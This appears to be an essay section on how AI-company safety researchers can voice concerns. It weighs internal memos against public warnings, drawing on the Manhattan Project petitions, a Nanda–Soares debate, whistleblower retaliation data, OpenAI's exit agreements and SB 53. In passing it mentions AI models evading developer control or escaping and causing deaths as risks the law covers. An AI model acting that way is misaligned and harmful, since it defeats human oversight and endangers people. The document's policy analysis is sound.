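In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments that bear on whether Ball would have done better if nobody had assigned him the role. She recounts both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They could choose among eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and all favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received from the others were scripted. Some participants saw only agreement. Others saw one member, "person B", argue for a high award, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were worded identically in both cases.

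Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

The second experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and then proposed as many solutions as they could. The participants either didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she believed it. None of these versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions. Only the dissenter who had not been openly assigned the role led participants to find more solutions and more creative ones.

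The believing devil's advocate was in almost the same position as Ball, and her failure was the surprising result. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone in a role as an actor, know they can't change her mind, and see in her none of the courage of a person who disagrees unprompted. But the experiments used brief typed exchanges between strangers, and they measured thoughts and proposals rather than whether anyone made a better decision. Nemeth had also doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before testing them.

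Her results count against Bénabou's advice to appoint devil's advocates. An AI company might do better to protect the people who already disagree than to assign somebody to disagree. A researcher offered the role of official sceptic should probably hesitate to accept it.

### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

A group of physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago tried both internal objection and public warning within about a year. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of the physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the government was considering how to use the bomb against Japan.

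On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, a physicist on the panel of scientists advising the government about the atomic bomb, briefed staff at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, his briefing set off a burst of activity. Nine days later a committee of seven had finished a report. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

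The Franck Report argued that the United States couldn't keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would make one much harder to reach, since other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then refused to surrender, the United States might still use it, provided the other nations and the American public approved. For readers who thought an agreement hopeless, the report added that a race would begin the morning after the bomb was first revealed, so it was better to delay revealing it and build up a longer lead.

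This was close to ideal as an internal objection because it was early, expert and specific, and it appealed to what its readers wanted. The advisory panel of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence turned the proposal down. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, which is odd given that verdict.

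Army censors edited the Franck Report as well. The report called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket, and they changed "million" to "thousand". They also inked out some sentences in every copy, as the historian Alex Wellerstein relates in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). When Ana's manager changed "this will fail" to "some concerns remain", the edit left no visible marks.

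Leo Szilard, one of the committee's members, had meanwhile been trying to reach President Truman. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes his attempts. In the spring he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it on. Szilard then drafted a petition. He first asked the government not to use the bomb at all, but over several drafts he softened this to a statement that attacks on Japan could not be justified until Japan had heard detailed peace terms and had a chance to surrender.

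In his 4 July cover letter to one draft of the petition, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues at other sites that people were blaming ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' crimes. He thought scientists on the project would have far less excuse for staying silent. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many people willingly signed the petition before the military stopped it as a security risk. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, Edward Teller meant to circulate it, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

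*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers by 17 July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and detested Szilard, had insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. By the time it reached the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, Stimson was in Europe with Truman. His assistant filed it as secret, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

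Szilard's milder wording may have won him signatures, but the president never read the petition, so it is little evidence of whether softening works. It does show how thoroughly an official channel can fail when the person who controls it dislikes the message. Groves then looked for evidence of wrongdoing so that he could punish Szilard, and many of the signers later failed to get security clearance.

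After the United States dropped its bombs in August 1945, the scientists could speak openly. The May–Johnson bill, introduced in Congress that October, would have let military officers run the country's atomic programme and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos campaigned against it by forming associations, lobbying members of Congress and talking to the press. Szilard testified against the bill. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and used it to continue the argument. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported May–Johnson. The campaigners backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and in August 1946 Truman signed a version of it that gave control to a commission of five civilians.

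The scientists' success in 1946 does not show that the public route worked better than the private one, because almost everything else had changed too. A public warning in July 1945 would have been a crime in wartime and would have told Japan about the bomb. A year later the war was over, the bomb's existence was public, and the physicists were famous for having built it. The decision in 1945 fell to a handful of officials who had only weeks to make it and were all used to the idea that the bomb would be used. Several hundred legislators took months over the 1946 decision. Many of them had no settled view, and some powerful people in Washington wanted civilian control anyway. The scientists were also asking for less, since their new cause was about who should manage the weapon, while the Franck Report had opposed its surprise use.

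The public campaign also failed to secure what the Franck committee cared about most, an agreement on international control. The new civilian commission went on building bombs. The committee had guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The exchange between Nanda and Soares

In September 2025, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares argued about whether safety researchers at AI companies should behave more like the Szilard of 1945 or the Szilard of 1946. The argument took place in the thread under Ishual and Bagiński's post asking such researchers to call publicly for a ban on AGI.

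Nanda said a ban wasn't remotely feasible politically. He thought anybody who considered a ban the most important goal had little reason to work at an AI company, and anybody who put more hope in smaller improvements would be foolish to spend influence on demanding a ban. Soares replied that he didn't much care whether a ban was feasible. He expected governments to act a little more sanely the better they understood the danger. He thought many policymakers couldn't tell whether the danger was real, partly because company staff never said the world would be better off without the race.

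Nanda doubted that a few more voices would help. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, was already saying that the situation was mad, other people were saying that it wasn't, and company leaders weren't asking anyone to stop them. Nanda would have been "pretty shocked" to see more than 50 employees, out of thousands, call for a halt. Even if half of all safety staff did so, he thought, the other half would disagree, and outsiders would see only a disagreement. Soares thought this missed the difference between a company warning of "lots of risk", which may simply be a way of asking for money or trust, and someone there saying "no seriously, please shut everyone down including me". He reported that elected officials had noticed that nobody at the companies said the second. He thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could make such views easier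 to express there.

Far more than 50 employees have since signed the letter of July 2026, but they didn't ask for a halt, so Nanda's prediction is still mostly untested.

Nanda worried that one researcher's public statement could lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He wasn't afraid that anyone would lose a job over a single statement, because he thought a company would be unwise to make a martyr. Another participant took his worry as evidence that insiders at Nanda's company had little influence to lose. Nanda answered that any organisation that cares about its image prefers to choose its own messages, even when it has decided to warn the public. He is probably right about organisations in general, but if one awkward newspaper story can destroy the researchers' influence, that influence seems unlikely to survive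 an attempt to stop a profitable product.

According to Nanda, a large company lets employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record if it trusts them not to produce embarrassing headlines. The press office may even demand the right to edit a podcast. An employee who breaks the unwritten rules won't necessarily be punished for her opinion, but she may not get permission again, and she could be fired if she goes ahead without it. Nanda tried to say only true things within these limits and to avoid subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He thought audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

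Soares said he was squeamish about this. He was thinking of a friendly aside, at the start or end of a technical interview, that the whole situation was crazy and that stopping would be better. If a company withdrew permission over such a remark, when Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies were calling the technology dangerous, he would suspect it of "alignmentwashing", or using its safety researchers to look responsible. He would rather the researchers left and said publicly that this was why. He pointed out that Hubinger could apparently speak this way at Anthropic and keep his job.

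Nanda admitted that some listeners might draw wrong conclusions from his own interviews, and called this a real harm that was worth accepting. His advice to audiences helps only those who know how much to discount what they hear, and as the case of the small investors suggests, many won't. His better point was that a large company is a collection of departments that often barely agree, and the press officers who want to avoid headlines aren't the people who decide how to train a model. A researcher therefore can't infer from a cautious media policy that the engineers will ignore her. Soares accepted that companies were incoherent in this way, but argued that if the press office issued a warning out of habit, the researcher should contest it and make senior managers decide. Either they would change the policy, which would help everyone else to speak, or she would learn something important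 about her employer.

The two came closest to agreement over internal memos. Nanda largely supported trying to change the culture inside a company, but said there were better methods than going public, such as writing a memo making the case and trying to get it widely read, or posting the most alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular internal channels. He added that most safety researchers had no public profile, so their colleagues wouldn't notice whether they had spoken out. Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, earnest and courageous attempts of this kind were probably even better than a public statement, but he still wanted people to mention their views whenever they spoke in public. Neither man therefore defended softening the message inside the company, which is what most of the argument for candour opposes.

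Soares thought that silent safety staff make the race look respectable. He argued that companies justify very risky work partly by pointing to their alignment research, and that if all the researchers resigned together and said why, policymakers would probably ask what was going on. Nanda was less sure. He said that much of the ordinary work of training a model is getting it to do what people want, which a company could easily present to a politician as alignment research. Most of the people who do that work don't think much about catastrophe and wouldn't quit. He granted that a mass resignation with public statements would have some effect, but not necessarily a large one in the political climate of 2025.

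If Nanda is right, when a researcher leaves on her own, the company loses real safety work but still appears to be doing it. That is a good reason to stay but a poor reason to stay silent. The company benefits from her reputation for as long as she works there, and she is one of the few people who could tell outsiders how much weight to give that reputation.

### When an inside objection is likely to work

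An objection has to reach somebody who can act on it. Szilard's never reached Truman, and the Thiokol engineers' never reached Aldrich. Burris, who also studied companies' communication networks, told UT Austin that managers at the edge of a network depend on others to learn what is happening in their own departments. Objectors also tend to lose access as the stakes rise. In Thomson's experience, the more sensitive an issue became, the more the experts were shut out, while exhausted senior officials skimmed briefing papers in limousines. A researcher whose research director listens to them today can't assume that the director will still be the one deciding when a decision is truly dangerous.

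Objectors are more likely to succeed when they ask for something definite that the listener can grant without abandoning his own goal. The Challenger engineers' request to wait for a warmer day met this standard. The Franck committee's proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb was definite enough, but the advisers had been told to help end the war and didn't believe a demonstration would do that. Quiet objection is therefore better suited to changing how something is done than whether it is done. An AI researcher may well persuade her managers to test a model for another month or tighten its security. She has much less chance of persuading them not to build it, unless they already partly want to stop.

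An objection is harder to lose or distort when it is in writing. At Marshall, the director heard about the engineers' two-hour argument by word of mouth, and it was described as an agreement. A signed memo with an estimate would have been harder to summarise that way, and would have let a later inquiry see who knew what. However, a censor can still alter a memo, and an assistant can file it away. Writing one can also be dangerous to the writer. Senators attacked American diplomats years after they had reported frankly from China during the Second World War, and Thomson thought the memory of this discouraged candid reports from Vietnam.

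Finally, managers pay more attention to people who could leave, as Hirschman saw. Thomson thought American officials rarely resigned in protest partly because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to go back to. AI researchers are better placed, and Soares believed that most could do equally good work elsewhere. But a researcher with savings and another offer can write a much franker memo than one whose visa depends on her job. Richard Ngo, who had been afraid to speak while he worked at OpenAI, suggested that employees could make the fear more manageable by looking for things to say that the company would plainly be wrong to fire them for, so that being fired would support their point.

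Quiet objection is effective partly because a public warning remains possible. Managers have a reason to answer an objector's memo if they know she could leave and explain why, but if they are sure she never will, they can keep her as a token dissenter and ignore her objections. She needn't threaten to go public, and a threat might well lose her the trust that gets her a hearing. But people who rule out going public under any circumstances give up some of the influence they are trying to protect.

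Ball's case shows that even all this may not be enough. He could reach the president, had an alternative policy and could afford to resign, but his colleagues had got used to his objections.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Since October 2026, some AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove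 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors supply the written record better than any employee could, because they can publish what they find. They also depend less on the company's managers, who don't decide their promotions. A worried researcher could treat one of them as the mutually respected examiner that a participant in the 2019 quarrel wanted. Unlike Ball, the assessors have no standing instruction to object. They are free to report that a model seems safe, which makes their warnings more informative.

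It is less certain that the assessors can get anyone to act. A regulator can fine or shut down a bank that ignores its examiners. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and can only hope that publication will embarrass the company or alert somebody who does. The assessors are also there by invitation. If they come to think that they will lose their access over one harsh report, just before a more dangerous model arrives, they will have the same good reasons to wait as Thomson's officials. The companies could reduce that danger by committing to keep the assessors for a fixed term, whatever the assessors publish.

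## What a public warning costs the speaker and their colleagues

The claim in Q2, that a public warning uses up trust and may lead to the speaker losing her job, is hard to test. Estimates of how often employers punish people for reporting wrongdoing range from 8 to 82 per cent, mostly because the researchers counted very different groups of people.

### How often employers retaliate

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers in other fields fared, to advise on a possible government office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds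 of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. When they couldn't establish a fact for every case, they gave a range.

Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers and unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent. At least four of the 30 received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent. One of those it helped was Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after a case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, but she had never worked for the company.

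Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. At least 83 per cent made their last report outside, so at least ten of the fifteen who began inside eventually went outside. This is weak evidence that quiet objection usually fails, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem after the first complaint has no reason to call a newspaper and does not end up on a list of notable whistleblowers.

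Studying only famous cases can also inflate estimates of how often employers retaliate. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers punish 200 of them. If 6 per cent of the punished people become well known, but only 1 per cent of the others do, the well-known people will include 12 who were punished and 8 who weren't. Anyone who studied only those 20 would put the rate of retaliation at 60 per cent, three times the true figure.

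Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got through to somebody, but point out that studies without this bias also found that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting and often have moral motives. Neither comparison tests the retaliation figure, which chance alone could shift by 15 points or more in a sample of only 30 cases.

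Surveys of less famous people give much lower rates. The CFA Institute describes a 2011 survey of American workers in which 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had faced retaliation. Most had probably told a manager, not a journalist. According to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, the figure was about 8 per cent among 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. Auditors may have some protection because finding misconduct is part of their job. The survey of auditors also suggested that those who complained anonymously and were then found out fared worse than those who complained openly.

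*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of these to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee's name became known, the employer had reportedly fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Many said afterwards that they wouldn't come forward again.

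That rate covers only about 17 people, because ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers Dyck and his colleagues studied in detail concealed their identity. Those 17 had exposed some of the largest corporate scandals of the time, when their employers had a great deal to lose, so the rate may overstate the usual risk of punishment. It may also understate that risk, because employees who expected the harshest punishment probably kept quiet and were never counted.

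An AI safety researcher who warns the public under her own name is about as exposed as those 17 people, so her chance of losing her job may be substantial. But she usually hasn't accused anyone of a crime, and rival companies want to hire people with her skills, so her chance of never working in the field again is probably much lower than theirs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also keep employees quiet without punishing anyone, if the employees have enough to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and came to think there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He first objected inside the company, telling Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. He resigned in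 April 2024.

OpenAI expected departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed, according to a reporter for the news site Vox who had seen it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned.

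Vox published its story on 17 May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would. He added that he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his reply.

Leaked documents soon made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known about OpenAI's provision on departing employees' vested units. According to the blogger Hasnain, OpenAI told leavers in one letter to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep those units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents from April 2023, and Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that he had known. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Kwon told staff that the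 provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Kwon apologised. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get approval before telling federal authorities anything. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

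OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but a threat that large can still deter people from speaking. A former employee who saw a one in ten chance of losing $1.7 million would face an expected loss of $170,000 for a remark that might change nothing. The secrecy also made former employees' silence easier for outsiders to misread. A journalist who heard no complaints from most of them about OpenAI's safety work could easily have concluded that they were satisfied, which is the mistake Carla made about her silent colleagues.

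On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Make no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, enforce none, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
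3. Let current and former staff raise those concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request goes furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees shouldn't reveal secrets unnecessarily and should first try an anonymous process once the company had an adequate one. OpenAI responded that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

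Five of the signatories still worked at one of the two companies, and four of them withheld their names because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed openly. A year later he argued against using influence on public calls for a ban. This was consistent with signing, since someone can want colleagues to be free to warn the public and still advise most of them not to.

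### What the law protects

The signatories complained that whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were legal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has since addressed part of that complaint. It bars companies that train frontier models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting that the public faces "a specific and substantial danger", even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

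Suppose the researcher with the one-in-ten estimate is employed in California to manage such risks. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the next model could escape and kill people, SB 53 protects her when she explains why in a blunt memo to her manager, or tells the state's attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that she has no explicit protection if she gives the same memo to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent. If her estimate is about AI in general over the next decade, a court might not consider it specific enough to protect, wherever she sends it.

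SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee may report a breach to the authorities, which gives staff a way to challenge an employer who plays down a danger in public. But the Act exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so managers who have deceived themselves, but whose belief was still reasonable, are in less legal danger than managers who lie.

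The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An employee can also sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have treated her the same way without the report. The largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. Such a rule would have made it harder for one hostile official to hold back an objection, as Groves held back Szilard's petition.

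Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had limited who qualified.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on her report in time or the danger is imminent. It covers relatives too, whom SB 53 leaves out. LawAI thinks that omission could deter many people around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. But the directive applies only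 to breaches of the law, and a company may be acting legally when it builds something its own researchers fear.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the amendment that August, when it was still a proposal. AIWI (2026), a campaign group that Koch runs, says the Act protects reports to supervisors, Congress or a regulator, so a general warning to the public may well fall outside it.

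Some broader AI proposals might have taken protection away by overriding state laws such as SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also have overridden state AI laws. By early December, the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI would have left stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had become law.

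Sayidali and colleagues think that the federal whistleblower proposals would help people too late. The proposals would make a gagging agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know this may never speak. In finance, the SEC can penalise a company just for imposing such an agreement, and in one 2024 case the penalty was $18 million. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, and an explicit ban on punishing whistleblowers by taking back equity. Together, these measures would have dealt with OpenAI's exit agreements fairly directly.

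Even good legal protection may not persuade many people to come forward. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002, after the Enron scandal, had any effect. Money seemed to work better. Someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can claim 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But when the researcher tells the public that her company is legally building something dangerous, the government recovers no money for her to share.

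### What colleagues lose

A public warning may also harm the speaker's colleagues, who, unlike her, did not choose to take the risk. Nanda, for example, fears that managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. A researcher who has spent two years persuading engineers to run an extra test could find them less willing to listen because of an interview she knew nothing about.

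Managers who fear leaks may also show sensitive results to fewer people. Suppose a company posts its safety tests where 1,000 employees can read them, and one employee in a hundred would notice a particular flaw, so about ten people would spot it. If managers let only 50 employees, chosen at random, read the tests, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them would spot the flaw. A researcher who publishes only her own estimate of the risk gives managers less reason to restrict access than one who leaks a document, although nervous managers may treat the two alike. Managers can also cut off outside testers, whose access, as Sayidali and colleagues note, depends on terms of service that the company writes.

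When worried people leave, the remaining staff's average estimate of the risk can fall a great deal. If a staff of 100 were split into five equal groups that put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent, the average estimate would be 9.6 per cent. If the 20 most worried people left, it would fall to 4.5 per cent.

| Who works there | Estimates, by groups of 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|
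| Everyone | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 9.6% |
| After the most worried fifth leave | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% | 4.5% |
| After the next most worried group leaves too | 1%, 2%, 5% | 2.7% |

The first departures cut the average by more than half. They also make the people at 10 per cent, who used to be moderates, look like alarmists. Some of them may soften their views or look for other jobs. Even if the company replaced the first 20 leavers with people as worried as its original staff, the average would rise only to about 5.5 per cent.

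Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, and told Fortune (2024) that people had been "individually giving up". Nobody measured the opinions of those who stayed, so the effect on average concern is a guess.

When concerned employees resign, the remaining staff are more complacent on average, even if those who left said nothing and the public learned nothing. A researcher who warns the public and stays doesn't lower the staff's average level of concern unless her employer forces her out. The people who gave up also left for reasons other than a public warning. The worry about complacency is therefore a reason to hesitate before resigning, and only indirectly a reason to keep quiet.

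Departures can also alarm the people left behind. If a respected colleague gives up a good job over safety, that is some evidence that she has seen something serious. But in the example, the remaining 80 people would have to more than double their estimates to restore the average. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024, the New York Times reported that their exits had spurred others to speak out, but most of those people had already left too.

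### Staying, being fired and leaving

Advocates of candour can point to people who spoke publicly and kept their jobs. Nanda was still at Google DeepMind more than a year after he signed the 2024 letter, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon without leaving Anthropic. But these are only two researchers, both well known, and a company may be more careful about firing them than about firing a little-known junior engineer. Nanda had also asked for a right to warn, which is milder than giving a warning. About 1,300 employees signed the letter of July 2026, but Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, so signing probably took little courage, at least at his company.

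Some people argue that even being fired can serve the speaker's purpose, because the public learns why she was fired. Leopold Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had fired him after he wrote a memo about its security. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but warned readers that they had heard only one side. OpenAI hadn't replied after more than a week. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the firing had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

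In both cases the public learned that there had been a dispute but not who was right, so this reply rests on two contested dismissals. Both dismissals also seem to have followed objections made inside the company, which suggests that quiet objection isn't always safe. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is a better example of a punishment that backfired on the employer. OpenAI's threat to his equity became news, and the company then withdrew the threat for nearly everyone else. But that is also only one case, and it depended on a reporter obtaining a secret agreement.

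There is more evidence that leaving frees people to speak. Kokotajlo told TIME that he valued his "freedom to speak up" above roughly $2 million. William Saunders, another signatory of the 2024 letter, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024). In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, supported Elon Musk against the company in a court filing. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, so his AI career had evidently survived. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. He has also spoken freely since.

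Twelve of these thirteen people were speaking about the same company. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to stay silent for life. Former employees remain bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements, and what they know goes out of date. Saunders had been gone for seven months when he testified, and he could no longer ask colleagues at work what the newest model had done.

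## What makes a warning believed or dismissed

Saunders and Coxon were speaking to people who couldn't look inside the companies themselves. These listeners had to judge both whether the speaker was sincere and whether he was right. Arguments about AI warnings often confuse the two questions. Supporters mention what the speaker gave up, which is evidence that he is sincere, and critics reply that he offered no proof, which concerns whether he is right.

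### What a costly warning proves

Suppose Farah, a journalist, hears an AI company employee say publicly that his company's work could kill everyone. She has heard a lot of hype and starts out thinking there is only a 30 per cent chance that he believes it. Bayes' rule gives her new odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{insincere}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{sincere})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{insincere})}.$$

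If the employer enjoys the attention, an employee loses nothing by giving a warning, and insincere employees will do it almost as readily as sincere ones. Suppose 50 per cent of sincere employees would give the warning and 40 per cent of insincere ones. The ratio of these two figures, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.25, and Farah's belief that the employee is sincere rises only to about 35 per cent. If he would lose his job and a lot of money, fewer people would give the warning, perhaps 20 per cent of sincere employees but only 2 per cent of insincere ones. The ratio is then 10, and her belief rises to about 81 per cent.

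Economists call an act a costly signal when it persuades because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss it brings. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, sending a message brings no loss in itself.

This creates a trade-off for laws like SB 53. If an employee can warn people without losing anything, his warning is weaker evidence that he is sincere. But more of his colleagues will be willing to speak, and listeners can compare their accounts.

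Farah still has to decide whether the danger is real. Suppose she puts the chance at 20 per cent. She thinks that 3 in 100 sincere researchers would resign with a warning if the danger were real, and 2 in 100 if it weren't, because the work attracts worriers and some would have become alarmed anyway. Even if she is certain that this researcher is sincere, her estimate rises only to 27 per cent. A greater personal sacrifice by the researcher wouldn't help her much, because people who are sincerely mistaken will make sacrifices as willingly as people who are right.

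### Coxon's shares

Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares, because he resigned two months before they would have vested. He therefore had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he put it in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised much of what he wrote but thought the loss protected him from the accusation that he was preaching restraint while waiting to get rich when Anthropic went public.

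He still has shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. How they bear on his motives depends on how warnings affect share prices. If warnings frighten investors and bring regulation, he put his own money at risk by speaking, which makes him more credible. But if they advertise the whole industry, as some of his critics believe, he may profit. People will therefore judge his shares by whether they already believe that warnings are marketing.

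People can also gain fame or a job with campaigners from a warning, so forfeiting shares doesn't prove that they are sincere. But someone who only wanted attention could have waited another two months and had the shares as well.

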